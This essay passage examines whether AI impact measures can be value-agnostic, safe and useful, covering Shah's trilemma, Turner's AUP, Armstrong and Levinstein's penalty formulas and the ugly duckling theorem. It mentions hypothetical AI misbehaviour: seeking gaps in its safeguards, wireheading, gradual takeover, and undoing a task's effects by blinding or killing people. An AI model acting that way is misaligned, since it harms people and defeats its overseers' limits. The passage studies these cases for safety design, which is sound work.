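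American courts apply a similar idea when they decide whether to halt a project before trial. Some appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and usually ordered a halt. They made an exception if the order would also cause irreparable harm, for example by stopping people from removing diseased trees before an infection spread through a forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side, but added that money can seldom "adequately" remedy environmental injury.

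*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the former state, or if what can be done is "not enough". A judge can determine from evidence how long a river would take to recover, but whether a remedy is enough depends on what the people affected should have to accept.

The Rio wording is easiest to defend if "irreversible" describes how long a change will last, on a stated timescale, and "damage" expresses the judgement that the change is bad. Even then, both officials and a machine that follows a reversibility criterion need a cut-off below which permanent damage is too small to matter.

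### How small a difference can a machine ignore?

A restored lake never matches the old one exactly, so a test of reversibility needs a tolerance. One way to set it is to use the system's own fluctuations. Buhr and colleagues' collection of definitions includes one for climate models in which emissions overshoot a target and engineers later remove the excess carbon dioxide. Under this definition, an aspect of the climate is reversible if its average ends up within the natural variability of a simulation without the overshoot.

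That tolerance comes from the climate model and does not refer to preferences. But a difference smaller than the natural variation can still matter. For example, a permanent rise in average sea level might be smaller than the usual swing from year to year and still flood a low-lying street more often. Designers who use the natural variation as their cut-off have decided that the extra floods do not count, even if they never thought about them.

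Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, calls a choice value-laden if the evidence does not settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit has no such consequences, so it is not value-laden. An example of a value-laden choice is whether to assign a product's carbon emissions to the country that made it or the country that consumed it. Both methods are purely descriptive, but they lead governments to hold different countries responsible. The cut-off for calling a lake restored is value-laden in the same way.

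This does not mean that designers should fit every measure to what people care about. Ohnesorge's main example is the measurement of earthquakes. The early Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, which observers assigned from signs such as seismograph readings, "general panic" and destruction. Residents could check many of these signs themselves, and maps based on the scale helped to identify dangerous areas. But different signs could indicate different levels for the same earthquake at the same place. Seismologists had to set aside residents' concerns and use physical theory to get a scale on which they could meaningfully add and subtract.

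An impact measure is also a number that designers add and subtract, so they too may do better with a quantity that ignores some of what people care about. They would still have to decide how much of that quantity to permit.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued, for example, that people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

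"This difference is too small to matter" is a hypothesis too. Let p be the probability that a leftover difference matters to someone, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of removing it. On average, removing the difference is worthwhile when

pH > C

Suppose a software agent overwrites a table of measurements and restores it from a backup that kept only three decimal places. It estimates a 2% chance that someone needs the missing digits, and recomputing them would cost $10. If the table belongs to a school project and the missing digits would cause at most $50 of trouble, the expected loss is at most $1 and the agent should not recompute them. If the table describes an aircraft part and an error would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 and the agent should recompute them. The physical difference and the probability are the same in both cases, but whether the table counts as restored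 depends on what people stand to lose.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will act on them. The agent would report the 2%, and the teacher or the engineer would decide whether to recompute.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, and so has already judged the evidence for it sufficient. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a further claim about it. Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in a 2000 study of dioxin research. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Classifying a doubtful growth as harmless risks missing a danger,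 while classifying it as cancer risks needless regulation. Such choices shape the data before anyone calculates a probability from them.

An AI agent also has to decide what to do next. It can recompute the digits or leave them, and waiting for instructions has drawbacks too. It can pass the decision to a person, but then it has to choose which differences to mention. Restoring the table also changed a timestamp, the arrangement of data on the disk and the temperature of the processor. If the agent reported a probability for every difference, nobody would notice the one for the missing digits. If it reports only some, it has applied a cut-off, and Rudner's argument covers that cut-off as well.

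Designers could instead fix the cut-off in advance. Ohnesorge describes an older view, which he associates with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, that policymakers judge whether a standard is good and scientists only estimate how closely the facts meet it. Few philosophers now accept this as an account of science, but it describes the blood pressure cuff well. The agent might follow a rule to recompute whenever the chance that a difference matters exceeds 0.1%. It wouldn't need to weigh anyone's interests to do this, because its designers would already have weighed them when they set the rule.

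A single cut-off for every table suits only some of them, just as a single penalty weight suits only some of the three buckets. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the agent spends $10 on the school project to avoid an expected loss of $1. With a cut-off of 20%, it accepts an expected loss of $20,000 on the aircraft part. To handle both correctly, it needs information about what each table is for and how much its users would mind an error. The 2% is itself a prediction about what somebody will need.

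## Can an impact measure be value-agnostic, safe and useful at the same time?

Designers could solve the problem of the missing digits by telling the agent what each table is for. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the difficulty is general, and that no impact measure can do its job without some information of this kind. He named three requirements:

- The measure is value-agnostic, meaning that it uses no information about what people want.
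- It is safe, in that it rules out every catastrophic plan.
- It is useful, in that the AI can still do worthwhile work.

Shah believed that no impact measure could be value-agnostic, safe and useful at the same time. He said that he had neither proved this nor argued for it strongly enough that everyone should mostly believe it. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she more or less agreed with him.

In Shah's first version, the safety and usefulness requirements were only that the measure rule out human extinction and that the AI still do most of the jobs people already used AI for. Turner pointed out that nobody can prove a machine will never cause a bad outcome. Shah agreed but still aimed to rule out every bad outcome. A very capable AI with the wrong goal would search for whatever its designers had failed to block, so a single gap could be enough to cause harm.

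### Meeting two requirements at a time

Designers can meet any two of the requirements if they give up the third.

Shah's example of an impact measure that is value-agnostic and safe is a penalty that is the same for everything except inaction. Suppose the task reward is never more than 1 and doing nothing earns 0. The penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for any other course of action. Acting then earns at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent does nothing. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. The agent causes no catastrophe as long as inaction is harmless, and the penalty doesn't refer to anyone's values.

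An impact measure is value-agnostic and useful if its designers set every penalty to 0. The agent then does its task as well as it can, but nothing rules out catastrophic plans.

A measure can be **safe and useful** if its designers give it a complete and correct account of what people want. It then assigns a penalty of 2 to plans that people would regard as catastrophic and 0 to all others, so the agent can freely pursue the others. But impact measures were meant to work without such an account.

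Shah used the first example to criticize a list of requirements for impact measures that Turner had published in 2018. The constant penalty works with any goal and in any environment, and it never lets the agent take a more irreversible action than inaction. It fails only Turner's requirement that a measure rest on a natural concept, and Shah thought even that was debatable, since it is natural enough to say that anything other than inaction has an impact. He wanted the list to also require that the AI be able to do things.

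### AlphaGo as a catastrophe

One item on Turner's list was that an impact measure should be value-agnostic, meaning not "value-laden" as Arbital defines the term. The share of initially reachable states that the agent can still reach would qualify, but a neural network that scored how much "bad change" had occurred would not. Turner's main reason was that people need impact measures most when they have failed to teach an AI their values, and a measure that relied on the same teaching could fail at the same time. He also hoped for a concept of impact that humans and aliens would agree on.

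In 2020 Turner withdrew the list as a way to grade impact measures. He had also come to think that Shah's three requirements were "about right".

Shah objects to the value-agnostic requirement using the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Most people did not regard this as a disaster, but it would have been a catastrophe if humanity had valued being the best at games above almost everything else, even though the program and its moves would have been the same. As with Armstrong's three buckets, a measure that uses no information about values would have to treat the two cases alike, so it would either allow the catastrophe or block AlphaGo even where it is harmless.

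Turner first replied that the example depended on values, and that AlphaGo arguably had very little objective impact. Shah answered that this was his point, because a measure of objective impact would then have allowed the catastrophe. Turner asked for an example of a terrible outcome that really would count as low impact, and said he had not yet seen one.

Turner later replied more fully, arguing that an AI that wins at Go leaves people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. The loss is irreversible only for people who care about never having lost, and he thought human goals do not take that form. Unlike a lost game, actual catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals. He argued that the measure succeeds if people can recover from what the agent did.

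Wei Dai, also in the discussion, suggested a goal of that form: never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that people have such a goal. He argued that they want as little extreme suffering as possible, and that if they wanted none ever to occur, they would already have failed. Dai replied that people may want to avoid being *responsible* for extreme suffering, and that a powerful AI could cause worse suffering than any in history. Shah accepted that his own example was a bit extreme and that it was probably safe to assume people do not have goals like the one in it.

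Turner's reply assumes that people care mostly about what they can still do and less about keeping a perfect record. This does not make the measure value-laden, since it could work without information about what people want, like the blood pressure cuff. But its designers would need to be right about what people value, and Dai's example suggests that Turner's assumption may have exceptions.

Shah also asked whether a low-impact agent might break a vase, given that people can buy another. Turner said it might if its task was to break vases, but that otherwise even a slight penalty would make it go round the vase. This relies on there being an easy way round, as with the bucket by the pool.

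### Help that is as large as the harm

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether catastrophes must have a larger objective impact than the help people want from AI. He wanted AI systems that could design and enforce agreements, predict the effects of other AI systems and improve institutions. He thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one, in which AI would make the world change faster and faster, and people would understand less and less of it and come to depend on AI for every decision. He asked in what sense this would have a higher impact than the work he wanted AI to do.

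Turner answered that a good measure would limit how far any single agent could push the world, and would keep the combined impact of many agents within the sum of their individual limits. This might slow the process that worried Christiano, but it would also slow useful work, and somebody would have to decide how much impact to allow. By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about using such limits on advanced AI. He told AXRP that even if designers could reliably control the amount of impact, competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more.

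Shah tentatively offered his own example. Suppose people ask an AI to design a robot that cares for the elderly, and the design might also help somebody build a dangerous AI. Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Shah suspected that AUP would either block the request or permit a catastrophe in some other case.

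Part of Turner's defence was that AUP would respond to people's approval. If people dislike what an agent does, they may switch it off, and it can then achieve very little. An agent that foresees this expects a large penalty for the action. Shah replied that the more the measure relied on this effect, the less value-agnostic it was, and that if the effect was strong he would call AUP a way of learning values. Turner pointed out that nobody has to give the measure any data about values.

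They were using different tests of whether AUP is value-agnostic. The formula for AUP does not mention human values, but the penalty it produces can depend on them, because values affect what people are likely to do. AUP is therefore value-agnostic if the term describes only the formula, but if it covers everything that affects the penalty, AUP does not qualify in any world where people can switch the agent off. Either way, approval protects people only from harms they would notice and could respond to in time.

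### Does failure so far show that it is impossible?

Turner warned Shah against concluding that something is impossible because nobody has done it yet. He thought researchers had struggled with impact measures partly because they believed claims like Shah's. He wrote that it is often hard to tell a real impossibility from a problem one does not yet know how to solve. He had worked on his measure for two months, largely alone, and doubted that he had spent even five minutes on how to make it less restrictive. He compared Shah's inference to concluding that human-level AI will take thousands of years because one cannot see how to build it.

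Shah agreed that he had put the point too strongly, but he thought the comparison was unfair. He thought a fairer comparison was to the argument that current AI systems cannot form abstractions, so anyone with a plan for human-level AI should explain how the AI will form them or why it does not need to. He restated his claim similarly, saying that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument does not apply to it.

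This puts the burden on designers but doesn't settle the question. A proof would settle it, and one of Armstrong's examples suggests how one might go.

### The four-output AI

In a short comic dialogue by Armstrong, scientists announce that they have built a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. One turns on a green light, one a red light and one a blue light. The other either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, but the scientists can never remember which.

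Armstrong describes a utility function that gives 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during a certain hour, and an enormous negative score if one does. By that standard, a yellow light is a disaster, while an AI whose third output starts a war can count as low-impact, though nobody would normally call it that. Armstrong calls this a very stupid utility function, but it is a possible one, so an AI that had a low impact according to *every* utility function would have to avoid the yellow light as carefully as the war.

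A small proof makes the difficulty precise. Let O be the set of outcomes {green, red, blue, yellow, war}, and let I(o) be the penalty for outcome o. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0. A relabelling π rearranges the names of the outcomes. The measure I is unchanged by relabelling if I(π(o)) = I(o) for every outcome o and every relabelling π.

*Claim.* If a measure is unchanged by relabelling, it gives every outcome in O the same penalty.

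*Proof.* Take any two outcomes a and b, and let π swap them and leave the others alone. Then I(b) = I(π(a)) = I(a). ∎

The war and the yellow light therefore have the same penalty, c. Suppose that turning on a light earns a reward of 1 and that, because of a mistake by the designers, starting the war does too. If c is greater than 1, the agent never turns on a light. If c is less than 1, the penalty does not stop it from starting the war. If c equals 1, the agent has no reason to prefer any outcome to doing nothing.

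This is Shah's constant penalty again. The relabelling condition allows no other kind of measure, so the designers can choose only the value of c. The agent is safe but useless if they set c to 2, and setting it to 0 makes the agent useful but unsafe.

### Why real outcomes are not interchangeable

The proof assumes much more than that the measure is value-agnostic. It assumes that relabelling the outcomes leaves the measure unchanged, which means the measure can use no information about them, whether about values or physics. A value-agnostic measure could still use physical information such as temperature, which is enough to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a yellow light.

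Suppose the measure may also use facts about which outcomes can follow which. After turning on any light, the agent can switch it off and return to the dark room, from which it can bring about any of the five outcomes. After the war, it can do nothing further. Counting the dark room, the agent can reach 6 states at the start. It can still reach all 6 after turning on any light, but only 1 (the aftermath itself) after the war. If the penalty is the number of states the agent can no longer reach, it is 0 for each light and 5 for the war.

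| Outcome | States still within reach | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Any coloured light | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| War | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The agent turns on lights and does not start the war, even though its reward for either is the same. In this tiny world, the measure is value-agnostic, safe and useful. The proof no longer applies, because swapping the names "yellow" and "war" would make the description of which states can follow which false. That description stays true if "yellow" and "blue" are swapped, so the measure still has to treat those two alike. In general, a measure is forced to give two outcomes the same penalty only if some relabelling turns one into the other while preserving all the facts the measure uses.

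But somebody who really held the yellow-light utility function would find this measure disastrous. No single measure can therefore be safe and useful whatever people value, because for any action, as with the patch of dust, some utility function rates it as a catastrophe. Even doing nothing fails for some values. Armstrong describes a benevolent utility function that gives so much more weight to the present than to the future that any delay in improving the world counts as a mass killing.

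The other claim is that a measure could be safe and useful given the values people *actually* have, without using any information about those values. Neither the yellow light example nor the AlphaGo example rules this out. It depends on whether the outcomes people regard as catastrophic differ from other outcomes in a way a measure can detect.

Turner gave a reason to think that many of them do. In a later series of illustrated essays, he imagined robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into blocks of obsidian, the robots would be devastated, but most humans would not mind. An asteroid hitting the Earth would be terrible for humans and for any of the robots living here, because the robots could not collect pebbles after being destroyed. He called the second kind of impact "objective", meaning that it matters to agents in that place almost regardless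 of their goals. A few agents are exceptions, such as one that considers all outcomes equally good.

When Turner first tested AUP, he could not explain formally why protecting an agent's ability to pursue random goals should also protect what people want. His intuition, he told AXRP, was that different abilities tend to rise and fall together, since an agent that dies can no longer do anything. He wrote a second paper to find out what about "the structure of the world" makes this so. He also said that the comparison with inaction gives the agent a little information about what people want, because its designers assume that doing nothing would preserve its ability to do the right thing later. He expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on people's real goals.

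The table above also depends on someone having chosen a level of description at which the agent can undo the yellow light but not the war. If each state specified the position of every particle, the agent could not return from the yellow light either, and the aftermath of the war would be a vast number of states instead of one, because each arrangement of the rubble would count separately.

### No free lunch

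Shah himself gave a reason not to rely too heavily on arguments like the relabelling proof. He told Armstrong that his counterexamples resembled "no free lunch" theorems, and that people often solve problems to which such theorems apply. The best-known ones show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Learning methods still work because the problems people face have regularities that most possible problems lack.

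Shah mentioned research on programming languages as an example. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever crash. Programmers still use automatic checkers every day, and some guarantee that certain errors cannot occur. They do this by rejecting some harmless programs along with the faulty ones. An impact measure might similarly block some harmless actions in order to block all the catastrophic ones. This would make it less useful, but people might accept that if the AI could still do enough useful work.

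Shah made this remark while defending corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and he did not withdraw his doubts about impact measures. He was trying to work out why Armstrong's kind of argument convinced him against impact measures but not against corrigibility. He suspected that Armstrong was considering every possible utility function, while he himself was considering only things an agent might naturally want. An AI that had learned sensible concepts would probably not treat the yellow-light function as reasonable.

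Armstrong replied that this was his point, because somebody has to define, at least roughly, what counts as reasonable. Shah thought no formal definition was needed, and that informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion.

There is some evidence that values are harder than most problems of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a machine cannot infer people's preferences from behaviour alone if people do not always act rationally, because different combinations of goals and decision-making can produce the same actions. For example, a man who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise, or he may hate it but be bad at finding lifts.

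Choosing the simplest explanation helps in many problems of this type, but Armstrong says it does not help here, because the simplest explanations of human behaviour include the theory that people are fully rational and have never made a bad decision. This result weakens Shah's suggestion that an AI would work out for itself which utility functions are reasonable, if the AI had only human behaviour and a bias towards simple theories to go on. It does not count against a measure that ignores preferences altogether.

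### Turner's "choose two"

Turner later suggested a trade-off of his own, in which designers might have to choose two of the following three properties:

- The AI can have large effects.
- The designers do not have to give it an ontology, meaning a list of the kinds of things that the world contains.
- The designers assume little or nothing about people's values.

He said he had low confidence in this. He could see how AUP might allow small good effects without an ontology or information about values. He could also see how an agent might do a lot of good and avoid catastrophes if it had an ontology but few assumptions about values. He did not describe an AI that has large effects without a prescribed ontology. If the trade-off is real, such an AI would need substantial information about what people want.

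Turner holds safety fixed and asks how much good an AI could do under different assumptions. This allows for partial success, whereas Shah treats usefulness as a single requirement. An AI that could safely do only small jobs would satisfy some users but help little with the work Christiano described.

Turner was replying to Matthew Barnett, who had argued that people cannot train an AI to avoid unacceptable failures without making assumptions about human values. Barnett said he would be surprised if large effects could be combined with few assumptions about values. Turner advised caution about any argument that a problem "requires" information about human values, since framing the problem differently may remove the need for it.

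His test case was wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. An agent that judges each plan by its current goal, rather than by the reward signal it expects to receive, gains nothing by tampering with the signal. This solution works for any goal, so it requires no information about human values, such as why people disapprove of wireheading. The example shows that such information is sometimes unnecessary even where it first seemed essential, but it doesn't show that an impact measure can do without it.

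At the end of his series of essays, Turner estimated a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. He set aside the separate problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal that its designers write down.

The hardest part of his second combination is the ontology. Giving an AI a list of the kinds of things in the world means choosing a level of description, and that choice already makes some preferences impossible to express. An ontology that included lights and cities but not the movements of the air would suit almost everyone. But if designers chose it for that reason, they would be using information about what people want, even if they never wrote that information into the measure. To avoid this, they would have to choose the ontology for some other reason or find a measure that works without one.

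## Can a measure cover every kind of change and so avoid choosing?

Designers might avoid choosing what to include in the ontology by including nearly everything. If the measure penalized changes in salt, sea ice and share prices, the designers would not need to know which of them people care about. The AI would spare the things people value, though it would sometimes spare things nobody values as well.

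In the Arbital entry that defines "value-laden", Yudkowsky argues that a measure might avoid choosing which changes matter by covering more than the important ones. A boundary around only the changes people consider important is hard to describe because it depends on every detail of what they care about. A boundary that also includes many unimportant changes can be simpler, so a short description might be enough.

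He compares this to a library. Specifying one book of a million characters, in an alphabet of 32 symbols, takes 5 million bits if the text has no pattern, but a single sentence can specify the library of all possible books of that length. For the same reason, "any impact" might be easier to teach an AI than "impact we care about".

Yudkowsky also applies the idea to simulated brains. No simulation would behave exactly like the original brain, and whether one is good enough depends on what people want from it. Engineers could instead require the simulation to preserve a broad set of properties. A psychosis would disturb some properties in a broad enough set, even if the set also included properties that nobody would mind changing.

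Arbital's companion entry, *Low impact*, adds a practical argument for measuring change in general. An AI that gains new abilities may find harms that a blacklist of dangerous changes omits, and a general measure would cover those too.

The simplest measure would count every change, including the motion of every particle, but a rule against irreversible change would then forbid everything. Designers need a very broad set of variables that still leaves some changes out.

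### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein give the most explicit version of this strategy, which they call "twenty billion questions". The designers choose millions or billions of diverse variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They sort continuous quantities into bins. The values of all these variables in a world w form a vector V_w, and any two worlds with the same vector count as the same. The vectors therefore define a coarse-graining with a very large number of cells.

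Let X be the event that the AI is switched on, and ¬X the event that it stays off. The penalty is

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

The AI estimates how likely each vector is if the AI is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any vector. The AI then maximizes u − μR, where u is the reward for its task and μ sets the weight of the penalty, as λ does in the earlier formula. The designers cap u so that the AI cannot offset a huge impact with an even bigger success.

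Few people care how fast Io rotates, but its rotation rate belongs on the list because an AI that took the solar system apart for raw materials would probably change it. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the Moon's disappearance would count as a high impact even if people didn't care about the Moon itself, because so many things they do care about would also change. Including a variable can therefore protect what people value even if they don't value the variable itself.

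With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ possible vectors, and as n grows this number soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that adding variables will quickly make it harder for an AI to do something drastic unnoticed, since it would have to satisfy every constraint at once.

They also think the designers can define variables loosely. An AI whose goal was to protect the stock exchange would need to know exactly what a stock exchange is. Here, the designers can define the variable as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, and the variable would no longer mean what the designers intended. But it would still sort worlds into cells that the AI could compare. Nobody has to measure billions of quantities either, because the AI only has to estimate how much its own presence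 changes the odds.

The method is meant to detect sweeping changes. The widow's bath water would not affect R unless one of the billions of questions was about her bucket. Armstrong and Levinstein want to catch the AI before it takes control of the world, and they accept that an AI already in control could set every variable to the expected value.

### What the designers still leave out

Even this list cannot include everything. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is on, so no complete description can fit both a world with the AI on and one with it off. The comparison works only if the list omits that fact and anything too closely tied to it. The designers must therefore leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, but they can include the whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Because tiny disturbances grow unpredictably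 in systems such as the weather, Armstrong and Levinstein look for a measure that counts only the effects an AI could have foreseen.

None of these omissions depends on what people want. An engineer can work out which variables would reveal that a particular computer is running.

Armstrong and Levinstein also ask for variables that are as broad and diverse as possible, so a billion variables that all measured air pressure would not be enough. But calling two variables diverse means judging that they are unlike each other, and that judgement may depend on which respects matter.

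### How much does each difference count?

The designers also have to decide how to combine the variables. Suppose the variables are the results of ten fair coin tosses. There are 1,024 possible vectors, each with a probability of about 0.001. If the AI glues one coin to the table heads up, half the vectors become impossible and the others become twice as likely. Each probability changes by only about 0.001, so R is about 0.001, even though the AI has completely determined one of the ten variables.

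Larger vectors make this problem worse. If forty variables stay as random as fair coin flips whatever the AI does, no vector has a probability above one in a trillion. R cannot exceed that figure, even if the AI transforms everything else on the list. The designers could avoid this by comparing probabilities one variable at a time. The glued coin would then give a penalty of 0.5, because its chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer their formula only as one that could work, and they mention softer versions of it.

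Naiff and Goel also do not settle how to compare changes in different features. One option they give is to take the largest change in any single feature, but which change is largest depends on the units. Suppose the AI's work changes the air pressure in Dhaka by 1 hectopascal and the Shanghai index by 50 points. The index change is the larger number, but if the designers record pressure in pascals, the pressure change becomes 100 and is the larger of the two. Using probabilities removes the units, but the designers then have to choose the width of the bins, and a wide enough bin hides any change in pressure.

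Naiff and Goel quote an example from Armstrong in which a measure weights changes badly. An AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact depends on how much mass moves, killing every human would add almost nothing to the AI's total impact. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to people.

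A designer who wants to stay neutral might respond by refusing to weight anything, and counting every difference exactly once.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting every predicate equally cannot distinguish a large difference from a small one. A predicate here is a condition that each object either meets or does not, such as "is white". Predicates met by the same objects count as one, so each set of objects corresponds to one predicate.

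*Claim.* Among N objects, any two distinct objects share exactly 2^(N−2) of the 2^N possible predicates.

*Proof.* To construct a predicate, decide for each object whether the object meets it. That is N choices with two options each, so there are 2^N predicates. Now take two distinct objects, a and b, and require both to meet the predicate. This settles two of the choices and leaves N − 2 free, so 2^(N−2) predicates apply to both. The count does not depend on which two objects a and b are. ∎

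By the same reasoning, 2^(N−2) predicates apply to a but not b, and another 2^(N−2) to b but not a. Any two distinct objects therefore differ on 2^(N−1) predicates, exactly half of the total.

The objects can be states of the world. Suppose there are only three: the original world, the world after somebody moves a cup, and the world after somebody burns down a library. There are eight predicates. The original world and the world with the moved cup share two of them, "is one of these two states" and "is any of the three", and differ on four. The original world and the world with the burnt library also share two and differ on four.

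Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this count, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. If an impact measure's penalty is the number of predicates on which the world differs from the baseline, every change has the same size, and moving a cup gets the same penalty as burning a library. This is Shah's constant penalty, because a count over all possible predicates stays the same when the states swap names.

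Some philosophers try to avoid the theorem by denying that every predicate stands for a real property. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows that several natural restrictions fail. If philosophers discard only the predicates that nothing satisfies, every pair of things still shares the same number of predicates. If they keep only the most specific predicates, of which each thing satisfies exactly one, two different things share none. The metaphysician David Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the three buckets) accepted properties such as being red and square but rejected "red or square" and "not red". Blumson argues that these rules leave each thing with at most one property, so different things have nothing in common.

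Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates but weight them differently. Watanabe recommended this too. According to *Four Cubes* (2020), he held that two objects are similar only if they share the more important predicates. Blumson reports that Nelson Goodman took the weights to be subjective degrees of importance, while David Lewis took them to be objective degrees of naturalness.

### Goodman's suitcases

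Goodman had made the same counting argument in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, where he also gave the example of luggage at an airport. A spectator may compare the bags by shape, size and colour. The pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers care more about each bag's destination and owner. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when.

Whether something has been restored also depends on which respects matter. Suppose a baggage robot drops a suitcase into the sea and loads another of equal weight. The aircraft is back in its old state for the pilot's calculations, but the passenger has lost her luggage. A robot that counted every respect equally would not adopt either the pilot's standard or the passenger's, because it would treat all replacements as equally different from the lost suitcase.

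Goodman thought this made similarity nearly useless as a philosophical tool. Other researchers have since shown that it can be precise. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula for how similar a thing a is to a thing b:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A∖B) − β f(B∖A)

Here A and B are the features of the two things, f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β weight the shared features against the distinguishing ones. The formula gives a definite answer once someone has supplied the features, f and the three constants. In Tversky's experiments these came from the people making the comparison, and an impact measure also needs a source for them.

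### Would simpler predicates break the tie?

The weights might come from a source that has nothing to do with people, so that nobody has to tell the machine what people want. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting each set of objects by the length of a program that generates it, with shorter programs getting larger weights. "The library is standing" presumably has a much shorter program than an arbitrary jumble of unrelated worlds. The theorem's equal count then no longer applies, and burning the library can count as a bigger change than moving a cup.

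This answers the claim that only values can break the tie. Whether simplicity breaks it in the right place is harder to establish.

One difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. An emerald is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. "Grue" seems clumsy to an English speaker because it combines green and blue, but "green" would seem just as clumsy to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", since it means grue if somebody examines the thing before the date and bleen otherwise. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

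Armstrong and Levinstein met the same problem when they considered letting an AI extend its own concept of low impact to new situations. The concept "nothing happens if the AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits every case where the AI is off. This concept looks artificial, but they found no easy way to exclude such concepts in general.

The choice of programming language matters less than Goodman's invented vocabulary might suggest, because the shortest programs for the same description in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by no more than a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a description of millions of bits, but it could decide which of two short descriptions, such as those of a cup's position and a library's condition, counts for more.

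The other difficulty is that simple facts may not be important. Suppose a program needs 10 bits to specify the volume of water in a bucket and 25 bits to specify which bath the water came from, and each extra bit halves the weight. The volume then counts 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much as the origin, but the widow would give the origin more weight. The amount of mass displaced in the solar system also has a short description, so a preference for simplicity does not prevent the problem in Armstrong's example of the shifted orbits.

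Designers could instead keep only predicates that have causes and effects. Whether the library is standing affects what its readers can do tomorrow, whereas whether the world belongs to a jumbled set affects nothing. Facts about causes are not facts about values, and in the example of the four-output AI, facts about which states could follow which were enough to separate the war from the yellow light. But a planet's orbit and the salt in a bucket also have causes and effects. The restriction removes the jumbled predicates and leaves an enormous number of others, which still need weights. Physics may offer further grounds for preferring some of them.

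So the designers can state either restriction without mentioning values, and a machine can apply it without learning any. But they need values to check whether simple or causal predicates give the right order, because somebody has to compare that order with what people would mind losing.

### Pink cars and a cure for cancer

Even after the designers settle on their variables and weights, people will still want the AI's work to change things. In an example from Arbital, an AI has to paint all cars pink, and people will notice and ask what happened to their cars. In another, the AI cures cancer, after which patients feel better, hospitals lose income and the population grows. A measure that covers every kind of change penalizes all of these effects.

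The penalty may discourage the work, and with an inaction baseline it also gives the AI a reason to cancel the effects of its own success, as the agent did when it put the rescued vase back on the belt. The AI might interfere with people's sight so that they do not notice the pink paint, or kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it was.

The designers could try exempting any effect that follows from completing the task. But the AI could then paint the cars pink with microscopic machines that copy themselves and might go on to consume everything else, and the exemption would cover that too. The obvious way to rule this out while still allowing drivers to notice the paint is to call one effect bad and the other okay, which is a value judgment. Designers turned to a measure of all impact to avoid teaching the AI that distinction.

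Arbital considers a more neutral rule, under which an AI may cause the usual consequences of finishing its task and no others. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, for example, and only a few lead to self-copying machines. But "most" has no meaning until somebody supplies a way to count the possible methods. The rule also fails when the usual consequences are bad. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if shutdowns typically release some.

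Armstrong and Levinstein describe a method that supplies the missing count. Suppose people want an AI to pick the best of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random process picks one instead. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Call the announcement A. The penalty now compares only worlds in which A happens:

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A) |

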